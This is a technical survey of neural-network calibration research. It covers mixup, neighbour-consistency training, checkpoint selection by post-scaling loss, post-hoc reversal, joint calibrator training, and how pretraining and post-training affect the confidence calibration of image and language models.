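To create overlaps in real data, Chidambaram and Ge paired every class in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN with another and changed 25% or 50% of the training labels to the partner class. They trained for 200 epochs without weight decay or similar measures, so that the networks would fit all the labels. These are some of the log losses on test data, averaged over five runs. The last column is the loss of a program that gives all classes the same probability:

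| Dataset | Changed labels | Standard | Standard, scaled | Mixup | Equal probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 3.53 | 3.21 | 1.31 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

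Mixup had a much lower loss in every row. On the CIFAR datasets, part of the difference comes from mixup's better accuracy. On SVHN, standard training was more accurate than mixup but still had a much higher loss. Mixup also had a lower ECE, except on SVHN with the original labels, where the scaled standard network had 7.0% and the mixup network 9.2%.

But in five of these six rows, the scaled networks did worse than giving every class the same probability. A well-chosen temperature would prevent this, since a very high one makes the probabilities nearly equal. Temperature scaling also lowered the loss by about 9% in all nine combinations of dataset and noise, although one would expect the best temperature to vary among them. The search for T probably stopped too early, as it did in other public code.

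A test on artificial data has the same problem. Chidambaram and Ge drew two classes from almost identical normal distributions in 300 dimensions. Giving each class a probability of 0.5 would result in a log loss of 0.69. The standard network had a loss of 4.30 after temperature scaling, and the network trained with mixup had a loss of 0.82. Both are worse than 0.69, but a correctly fitted temperature would have brought the standard network's loss close to that value.

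These experiments show that mixup can prevent extreme overconfidence when a network would otherwise memorise noisy labels, but not how much of the gap would remain after a proper fit. The networks also had almost no regularisation, which is unusual. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the scaled network had an ECE of 22.6%, while the networks of Wang and colleagues came down to about 1%.

### Do the gains survive a correction?

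Horowitz and Gal ran a fairer test in October 2026 by tuning the training methods on validation data, fitting the temperatures well and reporting log loss. On eleven combinations of dataset and network, they compared standard training with six existing training methods and their own new method, NeSCal.

NeSCal starts with ordinary training. After some epochs it links each training example to its ten nearest neighbours, according to the network's features. From then on it minimises

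log loss + λ × (average difference between the predictions of neighbours).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no class in common. The weight λ shrinks to zero by the end of training. Unlike label smoothing, the method leaves the log loss itself unchanged.

Making neighbours agree can correct a different kind of error from the one a temperature corrects. Suppose the correct confidence is 0.80 on one input and 0.84 on its neighbour. If the network gives them 0.95 and 0.79, averaging yields 0.87 for both, which is much closer to the correct values overall. If it gives them 0.95 and 0.99, both are 0.15 too high, and averaging makes the squared error slightly worse. Horowitz and Gal prove that averaging helps exactly when the squared difference between the two correct values is smaller than the expected squared difference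 between the two errors. Averaging cannot remove an error that both neighbours share, such as the general overconfidence that a temperature can correct.

The table gives some of their log losses before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset and network | Standard | Label smoothing | Focal loss | NeSCal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.207 → 0.186 | 0.229 → 0.219 | 0.182 → 0.181 | 0.184 → 0.170 |
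| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.197 → 0.158 | 0.184 → 0.183 | 0.157 → 0.157 | 0.175 → 0.157 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 0.878 → 0.849 | 0.897 → 0.895 | 0.846 → 0.845 | 0.803 → 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.879 → 0.807 | 0.839 → 0.837 | 0.768 → 0.768 | 0.776 → 0.761 |
| Covertype (tabular) | 0.252 → 0.248 | 0.277 → 0.259 | 0.365 → 0.293 | 0.250 → 0.245 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.813 → 0.731 | 0.641 → 0.636 | 0.785 → 0.707 | 0.802 → 0.729 |

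Temperature scaling also provides most of the calibration improvement that focal loss gave on the image networks. On CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, focal loss's lead over standard training shrank from 0.040 to 0.001 after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100 with the same design, about a third of the lead remained. Label smoothing was worse than standard training on all the image networks after scaling.

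The ECE figures show the same pattern that Wang and colleagues found, this time with strengths chosen on validation data. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of standard training from 5.9% to 1.6%. It raised the ECE of label smoothing from 1.4% to 2.5%, while slightly lowering the log loss. The ECE of focal loss after temperature scaling was 2.1%.

NeSCal kept more of its advantage. After scaling, its log loss was lower than that of standard training in all eleven cases and the lowest of any method in seven of the eight image and tabular cases. Some leads were tiny, such as 0.001 on CIFAR-10 with the WideResNet, but the lead on CIFAR-100 with the ResNet-50 was 0.055. In that case, accuracy also rose from 75.3% to 77.2%, and confidence became better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Temperature scaling would not have produced these improvements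 in the classifier.

The comparison may still favour NeSCal, because on each CIFAR task Horowitz and Gal tried at least 30 combinations of settings for it but at most two strengths for label smoothing. NeSCal added less than 1% to the training time of one run, so the search takes more compute than the method. The gains were small where the network's features were fixed or the network was shallow. On the text and tabular datasets, NeSCal lowered the uncorrected log loss by at most 1.3%.

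On 20 Newsgroups, label smoothing clearly beat both standard training and NeSCal, and it kept its lead. It raised accuracy from 76.9% to 83.2%, but Wang and colleagues saw no such increase with a different network on the same dataset. Focal loss was also inconsistent. It lowered accuracy by four points on CIFAR-100 in their experiment and raised it by one or two points in this one, where the researchers chose its strength by log loss.

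However, better accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower loss. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 was 94.6% accurate with label smoothing and 93.7% with standard training, but its log loss after scaling was 18% higher with label smoothing. This fits the idea that smoothing erases useful information. But a binned estimate of refinement error for the confidence alone was lower with label smoothing, so the lost information must lie in the probabilities of the other classes or in differences too fine for 15 bins.

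NeSCal also kept its advantage with more flexible maps. Horowitz and Gal combined every training method with five post-hoc maps, including Dirichlet calibration and three maps that use the network's features. With the best map for each method, NeSCal had the lowest log loss in six of the eleven cases. They chose the best maps using the test results, so the figures are somewhat too good for all the methods.

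### Blending images more realistically

Mixup fared better in another recent comparison. Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, argue that ordinary mixup trains the network on overlaid pictures that never occur in real life. They instead use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to create pictures of objects that are partly one class and partly another. A second model estimates how much of each class a picture contains, and this estimate becomes the label. The network trains on log loss for the original images and on squared error for the blended ones.

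For ResNet-50 networks, they report these ECEs, in per cent, before and after temperature scaling:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3.75 → 0.97 | 13.59 → 2.93 | 3.18 → 3.18 |
| Label smoothing | 3.27 → 1.58 | 6.73 → 4.23 | 3.21 → 2.51 |
| Focal loss | 3.42 → 1.07 | 2.83 → 1.66 | 2.03 → 2.03 |
| Mixup | 2.86 → 1.37 | 8.68 → 2.14 | 1.92 → 1.92 |
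| Realistic blends | 0.54 → 0.54 | 1.29 → 1.29 | 1.29 → 1.29 |

On CIFAR-10, standard training again overtakes label smoothing, focal loss and mixup after temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, focal loss and mixup keep an advantage, which for focal loss contradicts the 2026 comparison. The baseline may partly explain this, since standard training with temperature scaling ended at 2.9% here and at 1.6% in Horowitz and Gal's experiments, which used the same network design but different training settings. Luo and colleagues also took some of their figures from earlier work, and their comparison has no log losses after scaling, so it is weaker evidence than the 2026 study on whether gains from training remain after scaling.

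The realistic blends did best in every column and needed no temperature scaling. They also raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.8% to 78.8%. This required generating about 158,000 images for that dataset and training on two of them for every original. To separate the effect of the extra images from that of the blended labels, Luo and colleagues also trained on generated images that each showed a single class. Accuracy was then 79.2%, but ECE was 10.8% before scaling and 2.5% after. The extra images alone were enough to raise accuracy, but the better calibration depended on blending the classes.

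## Should training change if confidence will be corrected afterwards?

Training methods that limit confidence lose much of their advantage once the engineer also fits a temperature. If a temperature will correct the confidence afterwards, the engineer could ignore calibration during training and focus on qualities that a calibration map can't improve. The easiest way to do this is to change only which version of the network the engineer keeps.

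### Why the lowest validation loss is a compromise

Engineers usually save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after every epoch. They measure each checkpoint's log loss on validation data and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss. That loss includes calibration error, which a good calibration map removes, and refinement error, which remains.

Berta and colleagues found that calibration error and refinement error often reach their minima at different epochs. Late in training, calibration error can grow while the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart, as in the 2017 training run where test error fell while log loss rose. The checkpoint with the lowest sum of the two errors is then neither the best calibrated nor the one with the lowest refinement error.

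They propose a different rule:

1. After each epoch, run the network on the validation data and store the logits.
2. Fit a temperature to these logits by log loss.
3. Record the log loss at that temperature.
4. When training ends, keep the checkpoint with the lowest recorded loss, together with its temperature.

The loss after scaling is an estimate of the refinement error, and the drop from scaling is an estimate of the calibration error. In an invented training run, the figures might look like this:

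| Epoch | Log loss | Best T | Log loss after scaling | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 2.1 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Calibration is best at epoch 20, and log loss before temperature scaling is lowest at epoch 30. After scaling, however, the loss is lower at epoch 40 (0.48) than at epoch 30 (0.52).

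The new rule picks the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, so its scaled loss on that data can't be higher than the old rule's. This guarantee doesn't extend to new data. Fitting the temperatures takes little compute, but training has to continue past the point where the unscaled loss starts to rise, so an engineer who used to stop there has to run extra epochs.

A more flexible calibration map could in principle estimate the refinement error better, but it would also fit more of the noise in the validation data, so a checkpoint could be selected by luck. This risk seems small when the map has only one parameter, the temperature. Berta and colleagues fitted the temperature and measured the loss on the same validation data, and this worked as well as five-fold cross-validation, which uses separate data for the two steps.

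### Results on images and tables

They trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet ten times each on three image datasets. Each run lasted 300 epochs and used a tenth of the training images for validation. They then compared four ways of choosing the checkpoint, and fitted a temperature to the chosen network in every case. The average test log losses were:

| Dataset and network | Chosen by log loss | By Brier score | By accuracy | By log loss after scaling |
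| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the new rule lowered the loss by about 3% with both networks, well outside the uncertainty of the averages. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain came from better probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18's loss fell by 4% and its accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, but choosing by Brier score did just as well. On SVHN, the rule made almost no difference.

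The Brier score reacts less than log loss to sudden changes in calibration error. Berta and colleagues therefore suggest it to people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch, although on CIFAR-100 it was no better than log loss. They also observed that the learning-rate schedule and regularisation strength affect how calibration error develops. They turned weight decay off in one illustration to show the two minima clearly, so the gap between them may be smaller in ordinary training.

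Their second test trained XGBoost, which uses boosted decision trees, and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 examples each. This time the rule was used to choose both the epoch or boosting round and the training settings, with 30 random settings to choose from per data split. Choosing by the loss after scaling helped on most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples. It also often gave better accuracy than choosing by log loss. Choosing by accuracy often led to a poor log loss even after scaling.

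Results on the smaller datasets were too noisy to show which rule was better. The advantage became visible at about 10,000 examples, of which 1,600 were for validation. With XGBoost, 30 settings and up to 1,000 rounds give up to 30,000 candidates, so choosing among them with only 160 examples probably depends a lot on luck.

### Two minima in logistic regression

Separate minima also occur outside deep networks. Berta and colleagues analysed logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on log loss, with a penalty on large weights. Weakening the penalty is similar to training for longer, because it lets the weights grow. Their analysis used the earlier model of two equally common classes with normally distributed inputs, and let the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion.

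In this setting they could calculate both errors for every penalty strength, and the two were generally lowest at different strengths. Temperature scaling can remove all of the calibration error in this model, so the best penalty is the one with the lowest refinement error, even if the classifier is badly calibrated before scaling.

In one case, with half as many features as training examples and a best possible error rate of 10%, choosing by refinement error lowered the final log loss by 2%. The reduction reached 25% in the most favourable settings, where the two minima were far apart.

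Which minimum comes first depends on the features. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error reaches its minimum first as the penalty weakens, and choosing by log loss stops too early. If a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error can reach its minimum first, and choosing by log loss stops too late. Berta and colleagues suggest that genomics may be like this. The new rule therefore doesn't always favour longer training.

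### Post-hoc reversal

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, had already recommended choosing checkpoints by their performance after correction. They found that one network can perform better than another as trained but worse after both go through the same post-hoc steps, an effect they call post-hoc reversal.

The three steps they studied are temperature scaling, weight averaging and ensembling. Weight averaging produces a single network by averaging the network's weights over all checkpoints up to a given epoch. Ensembling here averages the logits of eight separately trained networks after giving each its own temperature.

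The effect was strongest with noisy data. CIFAR-10-N contains CIFAR-10 images with new labels from human annotators, and in its noisiest version about 40% of the labels are wrong. The researchers also used satellite images with 62 types of land use, in a version whose test images differ systematically from the training images. They chose the epoch either by the validation error of the single network or by the validation error after all three steps:

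| Dataset | Epoch chosen by | Epoch | Test error, single network | Test error after all three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | single network | 92 | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | all three steps | 96 | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest labels | single network | 10 | 46.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-10, noisiest labels | all three steps | 24 | 49.7% | 42.9% |
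| Satellite images | single network | 3 | 49.3% | 46.7% |
| Satellite images | all three steps | 50 | 50.1% | 41.6% |

(The test labels are as noisy as the training labels, which keeps every error rate on the noisiest labels high. The epochs chosen by the single network are averages over eight runs.)

On the noisiest labels, the single networks from epoch 24 were about three points worse than those from epoch 10, but their ensemble was 1.4 points better. With the original labels, the choice of epoch hardly mattered.

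Temperature scaling can't explain these drops in error. At a fixed checkpoint it leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the fall from 49.7% to 42.9% comes from weight averaging and ensembling. (The temperatures contribute indirectly, because they determine how much each network's logits count in the ensemble.)

Averaging may help because it tends to cancel what is unstable, and networks learn wrong labels less stably than correct ones. On the noisiest labels, predictions for mislabelled training images changed from one epoch to the next about twice as often as predictions for correctly labelled ones. During the epochs when the reversal occurred, weight averaging lowered the training error on the correct labels and raised it on the wrong ones.

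Temperature scaling does reverse the trend in log loss over training. A network that has memorised a wrong label becomes confidently wrong on similar new inputs, so its log loss can rise while its error rate is still falling. On the noisiest labels, the best temperature increased during training. On satellite images from the same source as the training data, a single network's log loss before scaling was 1.58 at epoch 2 and 2.83 at epoch 50. An engineer using those figures would keep the network from epoch 2, but after scaling, the networks from the last epoch had a good log loss and error rate. Temperature scaling can therefore affect a single network's accuracy only through the choice of checkpoint.

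Reversal also affected other decisions, such as the choice of learning rate schedule and network width. On the satellite images, a constant learning rate gave the worst single networks but the best results after the post-hoc steps. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the best single network had about 10 filters in its first group of layers, while the ensemble of averaged networks had its lowest error with about 50. When Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to follow instructions, the model's log loss got worse from the first epoch to the second, while the corrected version's log loss improved.

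The gains were small on some other data. On five prediction tasks from the US census, choosing the epoch after all three steps lowered log loss by at most 0.005. On a task that assigns online discussions to one of 11 forums, this choice raised the error from 50.3% to 51.3%. Ranjan and colleagues expect little difference between the two ways of choosing the epoch if the labels are clean, the data are plentiful or the training is heavily regularised.

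### Encouraging overconfidence

If a later correction makes overconfidence harmless, a training loss could even encourage it. Wang and colleagues tried this by reversing focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already fits well. Their inverse focal loss gives such examples more weight:

−(1 + p_y)^γ log p_y

With γ = 3, inverse focal loss multiplies an example's log loss by 6.9 if the true class has a probability of 0.9, and by 2.2 if that probability is 0.3. The idea is that networks trained to be less confident seem to lose information about which examples are hard, so training them to be more confident might preserve more of it. The researchers first considered using negative strengths for label smoothing and the logit penalty, but even very small negative values led to extremely low accuracy or made training fail.

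Inverse focal loss made the networks more overconfident in most cases, as expected. After temperature scaling, its ECE was lower than that of log loss on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN. On 20 Newsgroups, ordinary focal loss with γ = 1 gave the best result. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, inverse focal loss beat log loss on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Raising γ did not consistently improve results, and large values reduced accuracy on 20 Newsgroups.

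Even the successes are weak evidence. Ordinary training followed by temperature scaling already had an ECE of about 1% on the two CIFAR datasets, and much of that could be binning noise. Wang and colleagues report no log losses that could confirm the gain.

Another reason for caution is theoretical, as inverse focal loss is not proper. Suppose there are two classes and γ is 3. If the true chance of the first class is 0.8, the expected loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.97, which a temperature of 2.6 would correct. If the true chance is 0.6, the expected loss is lowest at about 0.94, which would need a temperature of 6.8, so no single temperature can correct both forecasts.

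### Training the network and the calibrator together

The opposite view is that training and calibration should not be separate steps at all. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, describe the whole task as a problem with two levels:

upper level: choose the calibrator c that minimises E[loss(c(f*(x)), y)]

lower level: f* is a network f that minimises E[loss(f(x), y)]

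This has the form of a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and anticipates how a follower will respond. The calibrator is the leader and the network is the follower.

Post-hoc calibration solves the lower level by training the network, freezes the network, and then solves the upper level by fitting the calibrator. Kalampalikis and colleagues argue that this is generally optimal only if the lower level has a single solution. A neural network can usually reach many solutions that fit the training data about equally well, and some may be easier to calibrate than others. If training settles on one without taking the calibrator into account, the network and calibrator together may perform worse than they could have.

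That is a fair objection to freezing an arbitrary network, but answering it doesn't require joint training. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling also takes the calibrator into account, at least among the networks that one training run produces.

The method itself is much simpler than the two-level problem. Both levels use log loss on the same batches of training data, and every step updates both parts at once:

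calibrator ← calibrator − λ_c × gradient

network ← network − λ_f × gradient

The calibrator's learning rate, λ_c, has to be smaller than the network's, λ_f. The calibrator can be a temperature or a matrix, but Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend using the network's own last layer, which adds no parameters. On CIFAR-100, they set the last layer's learning rate to one hundredth of that used for the other layers. The method needs no separate calibration set and no second stage.

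After these simplifications, both levels lower the same training loss, as in ordinary training. The right temperature can't be learned from examples that the network has memorised. Any benefit probably comes from the slower learning rate, which limits how quickly the last layer can inflate the logits.

The main test used ResNet-101 networks, trained from scratch on three datasets of small images with five runs each. The average log losses were:

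| Dataset | Ordinary training | With a temperature | With matrix scaling | Joint training, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.98 | 1.78 | 19.10 | 1.08 |

Joint training was clearly best on CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling had 10,100 parameters to fit on only 2,500 images and failed to converge. On CIFAR-10, joint training only matched temperature scaling, and matrix scaling, fitted on 10,000 validation images, did much better than both.

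The jointly trained network's lower loss on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret. The network was also more accurate, at 70.5% against 65.0%, so part of the lower loss comes from better classification. Kalampalikis and colleagues tuned the learning rates for their own method and divided them by ten every ten epochs, but trained the ordinary networks with a learning rate of 0.0001. The comparison does not include a network with the joint method's schedule and the same learning rate in every layer, which would show what the slower last layer contributes.

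The temperature also looks poorly fitted. It lowered the ordinary network's ECE, measured with ten bins, from 26.6% to only 18.9%, while joint training reached 8.0%. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, temperature scaling reduced ECE to 1.35%. Kalampalikis and colleagues fitted their temperatures with the original 2017 code but used the newer Probmetrics package for the other post-hoc maps.

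Training and calibrating in separate steps has given better probabilities elsewhere. Berta and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached a log loss of 0.98 on CIFAR-100 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training and temperature scaling, while the jointly trained ResNet-101, a much larger network, reached 1.08 and 0.38. The training recipes differ, so these figures don't prove that joint training is worse, but they suggest that it was compared with weak baselines.

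Results with other networks and data were mixed. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, joint training had a lower log loss than label smoothing (1.19 against 1.26) but also a lower accuracy (67.9% against 73.6%). With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, joint training and temperature scaling both had a log loss of 0.76, and matrix scaling had 0.74. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the jointly trained ResNet-101 had a log loss of 1.57, compared with 1.19 for the ordinarily trained network with temperature scaling.

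Joint training may be more useful when one network performs many tasks. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 yes-or-no attributes in photographs of faces, which would ordinarily need 40 separate calibrators. Joint training gave an average log loss of 0.21, compared with 0.24 for a separate temperature for each attribute, but the temperatures gave a lower ECE. Fitting 40 temperatures takes little computation because the network processes the validation images only once. Joint training would mainly reduce the need for labelled data, but only to a limited extent, because the researchers still used a validation set to choose the checkpoint and the learning rates.

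## Do large pretrained models still need the correction?

Most of the networks in these comparisons learned a single task from scratch, often from about 50,000 images. Engineers now often start with a model pretrained on a larger and more general dataset, then use it as it is or fine-tune it (train it further) on their own task. How much correction such a model needs depends largely on what happened after pretraining, and the right temperature can be below 1.

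### Image models since 2017

The 2017 benchmark suggested that networks would become worse calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Several newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the 2017 networks. The best were vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which don't use the convolutions of older designs, and they remained the best after temperature scaling.

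The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the difference. Minderer and colleagues pretrained one residual design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, and its ECE after scaling was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They suspect that the architecture matters more.

The improvement did not continue in newer networks. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three established networks (ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT-B/16. The newer networks were underconfident, and although Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, they list heavy regularisation and data augmentation among the candidates.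 That would fit the earlier evidence that label smoothing and mixup lower confidence.

A single temperature corrected most of this miscalibration, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT-B/16's to 0.021. Neither a temperature nor the three-part mixture that adds the original and uniform probabilities changed the Swin transformer's ECE much. Two more flexible maps, an isotonic regression shared by all classes and a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, had the lowest ECE across the six networks.

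### When correcting underconfidence does harm

Hekler and colleagues also tested the networks on corrupted ImageNet photographs, with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels. The older networks' ECE rose with the level of corruption, as in other studies of dataset shift, but the newer networks' ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

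Distribution shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, so a network that starts out underconfident has some margin before it becomes overconfident. Temperature scaling removes that margin. Suppose a two-class network has a confidence of 0.80 on every input and is right 90% of the time. A temperature of 0.63 corrects this by raising its confidence to 0.90. Blurred images then lower its accuracy to 78% and its uncorrected confidence to 0.79. The uncorrected confidence is only 1 point too high, but the confidence at the old temperature is 0.89, which is 11 points too high.

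EVA showed this pattern. At the two highest levels of corruption, every post-hoc method gave it a higher ECE than no correction. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and the correction hurt even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, the correction helped on ImageNet-V2 but hurt on ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because they fool a ResNet-50. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 benefited on both sets. An engineer who fits a temperature below 1 and expects distribution shift might therefore do better to leave the network underconfident.

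The newer networks lost this protection after fine-tuning on medical images. The researchers trained four of the designs on four collections, which ranged from 780 breast ultrasound images to about 109,000 retinal scans. When they corrupted the skin images in one collection, ECE rose along with the error rate for every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The robustness on ImageNet therefore seems to come from how the networks were trained rather than their architecture. The two convolutional designs were better calibrated than the transformers on all four collections, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet. Temperature scaling and the mixture were more reliable than the flexible maps on these collections, perhaps because some of the calibration sets were small.

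### Why one pass calibrates and several may not

In a single pass over a large dataset, every example is new to the model, so its log loss on the next batch is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new data of the same kind. If its logits are too large for its accuracy, smaller logits would lower that loss, and training moves them in that direction. Pretraining thus continuously makes the kind of correction that fitting a temperature to fresh examples makes. Later passes reuse the same examples, so ever larger logits can again lower the training loss.

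Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) make the first half of this argument precise in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They prove that a model's confidence is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on that confidence would lower its expected log loss. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the yes-or-no questions it answers with 0.7 confidence. Lowering that confidence to 0.6 would reduce its log loss on these questions from 0.696 to 0.673. They then assume that pretraining finds every such improvement that is easy to learn, and support this assumption with weaker theorems and experiments.

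They also say that developers of language models watch the validation loss and stop training before it rises, while people who train image classifiers often watch accuracy and keep training after it rises. If so, a few epochs of fine-tuning need not harm calibration, provided the engineer stops before then.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) compares early and late stages of fine-tuning for two language models, and in both, ECE rose along with accuracy. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 95.3% to 96.7% and ECE from 2.4% to 3.1%. Temperature scaling could probably undo much of the increase in ECE, but perhaps not all of it. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed language models through ten epochs of fine-tuning and measured how well their confidence ranked good outputs above bad ones. That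 measure could drop by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, and temperature scaling can't be relied on to restore the ranking.

Good calibration after pretraining also applies only to the kind of data and task the model was pretrained on. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, can classify photographs without fine-tuning by comparing them with the names of the classes. In *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025), a temperature near 0.5 improved its ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so it was underconfident on both. In the same experiments, models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them, had a low ECE over a wide range of temperatures, so they had less need of a fitted one.

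### Language models before and after post-training

A language model can be used as a classifier if its prompt lists the possible answers, labeled for example "A", "B", "C" and "D". The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. An engineer can take the logits of the four label tokens, apply the softmax to these alone, and treat the resulting probabilities like any other classifier's output.

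Developers rarely release only the pretrained model, which is called the base model. They usually post-train it to follow instructions, first by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then often by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks approve of. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, report the ECE of three base models on MedMCQA, a set of questions from medical entrance exams. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, report it for the post-trained versions, before and after fitting one temperature. In per cent:

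| Model | Base | Post-trained | Post-trained, with a temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.4 | 38.0 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.5 | 23.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.0 | 32.4 | 6.0 |

The two papers split the data differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. But post-training raised ECE by 14 to 34 points, and a correction using a single number removed nearly all of the increase.

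The 2025 paper also follows Llama-3.1-8B through successive stages of post-training. DPO, the second stage, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. The Brier score here compares the confidence with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Stage | ECE before → after a temperature | Brier score before → after |
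| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.9% → 4.6% | 0.237 → 0.213 |
| DPO added | 25.1% → 5.4% | 0.282 → 0.212 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 25.2% → 6.0% | 0.282 → 0.212 |

DPO caused most of the additional miscalibration. After correction, all three versions had almost the same Brier score, so DPO seems to have exaggerated the model's confidence without making that confidence less informative.

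Large pretrained models are also overconfident on other classification tasks. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators, which decide whether a text is harmful. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model, far higher than for most image networks. Scaling with a single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

### Calibrated tokens and calibrated answers

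The probability of the next token is a useful confidence only if that token contains the whole answer. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, and each wording can have a low probability even if the model almost always names Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore distinguish next-token calibration from semantic calibration, which concerns the meaning of the answer. To measure semantic calibration, they sample 50 answers to each question, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence.

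More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Base models that answered directly were almost always well calibrated, whatever their size and whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were better calibrated than the DPO version.

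Reinforcement learning made the models in the tables above overconfident on multiple-choice questions because it trains them to maximize reward. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, answer A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. But if every right answer earns a reward of 1, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30% earns 0.58 on average, while always choosing A earns 0.7. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, whether that probability is measured over next tokens or over meanings.

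Base models that reasoned step by step through mathematics problems before answering were instead underconfident about the meaning of their answers. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right result and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, the confidence is 0.6, although the most common answer is right nearly every time. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on a harder, mostly competition-level set.

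According to Nakkiran and colleagues, pretraining calibrates a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers only if the model can predict from the question alone how those answers will be distributed. A model usually can't predict this when it needs several steps to find its answer. They tested this on school mathematics by training small LoRA adapters to predict the distribution immediately. The Qwen2.5 models whose adapters predicted it well were also better calibrated.

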